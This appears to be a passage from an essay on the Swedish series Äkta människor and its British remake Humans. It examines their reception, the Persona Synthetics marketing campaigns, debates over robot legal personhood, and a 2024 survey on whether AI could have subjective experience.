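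Mousoutzanis argues that synths can serve as metaphors for human bodies, and for society as a whole, under institutional management. Synths are machines and have no biological life to manage, but Mousoutzanis cites Foucault's own description of how institutions treat the human body as a machine that they can design, regulate and improve.

Biopower helps explain several parts of the story that the comparison with immigrants doesn't explain very well. When the health service puts Vera in Millican's house to monitor him, it manages a human body through a synthetic one. At the Railyard, the state controls the synths through the electricity they live on. It doesn't need to threaten anybody while the current is flowing, and Basswood turns that supply into a weapon. The mob fits less well, since beating people to death in public is the older kind of power that biopower was supposed to have largely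 replaced.

Reading synths as metaphors for human bodies also leaves out the question of what anyone owes to a synth. Laura and the Commission quarrel over that question, and viewers can follow the quarrel without treating Max as a stand-in for a human patient or citizen.

### The law outside the series

The Swedish series reached France while lawyers there were arguing about robots. In Les Inrocks' *Pourquoi les robots auront bientôt des droits* (2013), the lawyer Alain Bensoussan proposed a "robot person", modelled on the legal personality of companies, and said he was already creating it by contract for clients who wanted it. He insisted that his proposal was not *Real Humans*. *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, a French law-review article, reports, with a sceptical question mark, that he thought natural law might even provide a basis for it. Chatila calls the idea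 absurd. When a plane crashes during an automatic landing, nobody prosecutes the autopilot. Investigators look at who built it, who installed it and who switched it on, and he thinks robots need the same treatment and no more rights than tables or shelves. His argument is convincing for machines that feel nothing, but it would not have helped a court decide what to do with Niska, who made her own decision to kill.

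On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted to ask the EU to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. The proposal was about who pays after an accident, not about robots' feelings. The EU never adopted it, and in 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but this was closer to publicity than to lawmaking. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. By October 2026 no legislature appears to have made an AI system a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent an AI system from being anyone's spouse, so a widow like Florentine would have no marriage to bring before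 the court.

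## How audiences, critics and researchers took up the series

By the summer of 2014, broadcasters in more than 50 countries, including France, South Korea and Australia, had bought *Äkta människor*, according to Fau. Foreign viewing figures are harder to find than sales figures. When the Franco-German channel Arte showed the first two episodes, dubbed into French, on 4 April 2013, 1.35 million people watched in France. Nordisk Film & TV Fond reports that this was 5.4 per cent of the audience and Arte France's best Thursday evening of the year so far.

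The series attracted so much attention in Sweden that the Swedish Language Council put "hubot" on its list of new words, according to *Lars Lundström*, a page by his agents at Salomonsson Agency. The agents also mention the Prix Italia for best television drama in 2013 and a place on *Deadline Hollywood*'s list of the ten most influential international shows of the 2010s. They have an interest in promoting his work. The *Deadline* list presumably refers to influence on other television, and the new word shows that Swedes were talking about hubots but not what they thought of them.

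*Humans* began with a much bigger audience in Britain and then lost three quarters of it.

| *Humans* | Shown in Britain | Average British audience | Average American audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series | June–August 2015 | 4.12 million | 1.18 million |
| Second series | October–December 2016 | 1.93 million | 0.47 million |
| Third series | May–July 2018 | 1.05 million | 0.35 million |

This fall in viewers matters to any claim about influence because the legal and political parts of the story come late. About four million people in Britain watched Laura worry about Anita in her kitchen. Fewer than half as many saw Niska ask for a trial, and only about a million saw Laura argue with the Dryden Commission over what synths are owed. If *Humans* gave the British public any ideas about robots and the law, most of the audience must have got them from the first series, which covers the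 subject least.

### The Persona Synthetics campaign

In May 2015, a month before the first episode, Channel 4 advertised synths as if people could buy them. The campaign began with an unbranded television advertisement, with no mention of Channel 4, for Persona Synthetics, the company that makes the robots in the story. On Sunday 10 May a Persona Synthetics shopfront appeared on Regent Street in London. Two 90-inch screens in the windows let passers-by design a robot with hand gestures, and actors posing as staff delivered robots to the door. Channel 4 also ran a fake eBay auction for two synths.

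OMD UK, the media agency that worked on the campaign, reported the results in an entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards (2016). A million people visited the company's website in three weeks, 7,000 used the screens on Regent Street, and the eBay pages drew 250,000 views and thousands of attempted bids. Early coverage makes the website figure believable. LS:N Global's *Robotic ruse* gives 423,000 visits by 12 May, and LBBOnline's *Channel 4 Uses Synthetic Humans to Promote New Television Drama* (2015) reports more than 100,000 searches for the brand by the following day.

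The agency also claims to have created "a nationwide belief" that household robots were real products, but it offers no evidence. Nobody seems to have asked visitors to the shop or the website what they believed, and people may well have bid on a robot as a joke. According to another Cannes Lions entry for the same campaign, users were often "playing along", which makes the claim even less likely. The advertisements carried the hashtag #Humans and the address of a website that revealed the robots were not real. Channel 4 had admitted the hoax by 13 May, three days after the shop appeared.

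The agency claimed that 13.1 million people watched *Humans*, making it Channel 4's "highest rating British drama of ...". The Marketing Society gives the same number as views rather than people, but that can't be right, because eight episodes with an average of 4.12 million viewers come to about 33 million views. The figure is more likely the number of different people who saw at least part of the series, which would be a fifth of the population. Most of them can't have been regular viewers. "All time" is also an exaggeration, since the usual claim is that *Humans* was the channel's highest-rated drama since *The Camomile Lawn* in 1992.

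To promote the second series, Channel 4 pretended that Persona Synthetics was recalling faulty products. *Objective*, a case study by the newspaper marketing body Newsworks, describes full-page recall notices in the press. People who followed the story to Facebook could message a customer-service synth, a chatbot with over 700 lines of scripted dialogue. Partway through the chat, the synth became conscious and began to question the world around it. The user then had to decide whether to help it escape or report it to the company for "recalibration".

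This put members of the public in roughly Mattie's position and asked them to choose between helping the synth and reporting it. The awards entry from Channel 4's in-house agency, 4creative, in Cannes Lions (2017), gives the number of messages, over five million, but not how many users made each choice. It also mentions a "little Turing test" in which over 70 per cent of players thought they were talking to a human, without explaining how anyone found this out. Even if the figure is accurate, it has little to do with robot consciousness, because somebody who thinks a human is typing the replies has not come to believe that a machine can have a mind.

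The only published result that comes close to measuring how people responded to the series concerns its advertising. According to Facebook's *Channel 4 achieves a 13-point lift in ad recall*, a five-week campaign aimed at people aged 18 to 44 raised the share who remembered the advertising by 13 percentage points. Even so, the second series had less than half the audience of the first.

The 2015 campaign could have worked against the sympathy for synths that the drama invites. OMD UK says it set out to prey on people's fears about artificial intelligence. A passer-by who saw the shop but never watched an episode would have seen the frightening product but not Mia.

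### What reviewers thought

*Humans, Channel 4*, a review of the first episode in the British newspaper The Independent, called it the "same old robots-becoming-human plot" and pointed out that even the details came from a Swedish series. But the review praised the "uncomfortably plausible" London setting and connected it with middle-class guilt. Synths do the cleaning, crop-picking, care of the elderly and sex work that Britain mostly leaves to badly paid immigrants, and the reviewer asked whether it can ever be fair for some people's leisure to depend on other people's labour. The reviewer found *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's series of satires about technology, sharper.

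*Humans, Channel 4*, theartsdesk's four-star review, picks a comic scene as the best moment: Laura comes home exhausted from a court case in Leeds, finds Anita installed in the house and barks at her husband that he is taking it back. The reviewer also enjoyed the satire on the health service, but thought the hunt for Leo's fugitives was obviously influenced by *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film about a policeman who tracks down runaway androids. The review ends by predicting "distinct cult potential", which the later ratings tended to support.

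*The Telegraph*'s reviewer was less forgiving, praising the performances but finding the ideas old and the philosophy unoriginal. This is fair to the fugitive plot, since writers had been sending conscious androids on the run for decades before Leo and Max, but less fair to the household scenes. *Blade Runner* has no child who would rather have the android read to her because her mother is always in a hurry, and no caseworker who insists on replacing an old man's carer for his own good. The favourable reviews also single out these scenes, so the critics disagreed more about how much the rest of the series mattered than about what was good in it.

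Adriana Hamacher, an editor at the robotics website Robohub, defended the series against criticism in *The Telegraph* two days after the premiere. She took the newspaper's complaint to be that the series had too many concepts, and replied that people would soon need to think about all of them, including what emotion is and whether anyone can learn it. If these questions were already familiar in 2015, it is harder to credit *Humans* with introducing them to people, though old questions can still be open.

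Later series of *Humans* did better with critics and worse with viewers. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 89 per cent of 62 reviews of the first series were favourable, as were 94 per cent of 17 reviews of the second and all 13 reviews of the third. The show may have improved somewhat, but the scores probably rose because critics who disliked the first series stopped reviewing it.

The Swedish television critic Rosemari Södergren told Fau that *Äkta människor* may frighten people because its robots are enough like humans to replace them. She added that people have always been somewhat afraid of technology. The University of Sydney review calls the series "superb" but concedes that, as many users of the film database IMDb complain, the writers set up storylines in the early episodes and then forgot them or cut them back.

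### Whether the series changed anyone's mind

Several scholars who write about these series think such stories affect how people see real machines or real groups of people. Hellstrand and colleagues, for example, hold that shared images of a kind of person pass between television and politics. This is reasonable, since somebody who has watched Mia trapped inside Anita for weeks might find it easier to believe that a machine could suffer, or might hesitate before ordering a care robot around.

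No published study appears to have tested whether watching *Äkta människor* or *Humans* changed people's views about robots, or whether any change lasted. The academic work on the two series examines scripts, images and characters. Hallqvist, for instance, worked from transcribed dialogue. Koistinen writes that viewers feel uncomfortable on Mimi's behalf, but this is an informed guess, since she did not survey them. Researchers do think the general question is worth asking. The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies attitudes to artificial minds, lists the effects of stories about AI among its projects.

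Individual viewers' online comments are much weaker evidence, and some point the other way. The University of Sydney reviewer quotes an IMDb user who gave the Swedish series four out of ten and complained of its "lgbt liberalism". This viewer seems to have understood the comparison between hubots and minorities and disliked it. One comment proves very little, but it illustrates how people bring their politics to a drama as well as taking ideas from it.

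Professional uses are better documented. Hamacher recommended *Humans* to people interested in robotics because it "tackles the questions we should be asking", though she mistakenly calls Millican's broken carer Max instead of Odi. Wicclair used the remake to introduce bioethicists to problems about sentient machines. In France, researchers were asked about the Swedish series in *CNRS Le Journal*, as was the lawyer Alain Bensoussan in a magazine article on robot law.

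These specialists used the series as a convenient example that they could expect readers to know, but that doesn't mean it persuaded them of anything. The roboticist Raja Chatila talked about conscious hubots to explain why he doesn't believe in them. Bensoussan took care to say that his "robot person" was not *Real Humans*, and seems, if anything, to have found the comparison a nuisance. Use in teaching would be a better sign of lasting influence, since students might first encounter the question of robot rights through Mimi or Niska, but there is little public record of courses built around either series.

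The European Parliament voted for its proposal on "electronic persons" in February 2017, after two seasons of *Äkta människor* and two series of *Humans*. The timing alone doesn't show that either series influenced the vote. An insurer could have wanted a rule about who pays for accidents regardless of how television portrayed conscious robots.

The two series hardly come up in the public argument about AI in 2025 and 2026. The University of Sydney review, from April 2026, is one reader's look back at *Äkta människor* with newer technology in mind. It calls the series "AI before AI" and compares the hubots to a search engine that has learned to walk and talk. People now debating whether AI systems could be conscious usually start from real software, such as the language model that a Google engineer claimed in 2022 had developed subjective experience. That system had no face or body, so viewers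 could not use much of what they learned from watching Anita, whose face briefly reveals Mia, to judge it.

People rarely remember where their intuitions came from, and a viewer who pitied Odi in 2012 is unlikely to cite him in an argument about chatbots. The lack of mentions is therefore only weak evidence against the series' influence, though it isn't evidence for it either. There is decent evidence that the two series supplied a well-known example, and the agents say they added a noun to Swedish. The stronger claim, that they changed what people think a robot servant is or what it deserves, is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

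### What the public thinks

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about conscious machines for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They recruited the adults online and matched them to the national population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The AI researchers had all published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6.2 per cent of those who received the invitation took part, but the invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about consciousness, so it is unlikely to have attracted mainly people with strong views on the subject.

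The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, from which one sees and hears things and feels pleasure or pain. This is close to what separates Mia from an ordinary synth. The public's median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, rising to 30 per cent by 2034 and 60 per cent by 2100. The researchers' median estimates were 1, 25 and 70 per cent. Both groups thought it only slightly more likely than not that humans would be able to tell whether an AI system had it.

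Respondents then had to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Strong majorities thought such a system should be responsible for its actions and treat others well. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give a pet. Support was lowest for independence and civil and political rights such as citizenship and voting. This suggests that many Americans would hold Niska responsible for killing a man, but far fewer would want to give Mia a vote.

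The survey also covered "computing rights", which include maintenance and access to energy. The synths at the Railyard in the third series of *Humans* need these to survive. Forty-nine per cent of the public supported such rights, compared with 35 per cent of the AI researchers. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake, and they put this far below protecting animals or the environment and closer to protecting businesses.

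The public was more cautious than the researchers about building conscious AI. Forty-one per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build it, against 17 per cent of researchers, and 59 per cent thought conscious systems would be more dangerous to humanity than non-conscious ones. Eighty-five per cent of the public and 68 per cent of the researchers agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, but the survey question didn't specify whom the safeguards should protect, so Laura and the leader of We Are People could both have agreed.

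As Dreksler and colleagues point out, many respondents had probably thought little about the subject before, so their answers may not be stable. People may also behave differently from how they answer. Joe, for example, is fond of Karen and Sam but does not change his opinion of synths.

We can't tell from these results what *Äkta människor* or *Humans* contributed. The researchers tested whether age, gender, use of AI, political views and religiosity predicted people's answers, but not whether the fiction they had watched did. There is also no comparable set of answers from before 2012. By the time of the 2024 answers, ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half, and the respondents had encountered other robot stories throughout their lives.

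The sample would have been too small anyway. The first series of *Humans* averaged 1.18 million viewers on AMC, or about one American adult in 200, so roughly four of the 825 respondents would have been in that audience. Others will have watched it later on disc or online, but hardly enough to affect a national percentage.

People who already sympathise with robots may be more inclined to watch *Humans*, so asking a larger sample whether they had seen it would not solve the problem. For a fair test, researchers would have to randomly assign viewers to watch either *Humans* or a drama without robots, then ask everyone the same questions a month or two later. That experiment is still possible, but researchers can no longer compare the same Swedes' views before and after the first season of *Äkta människor* unless someone asked them suitable questions in 2011.
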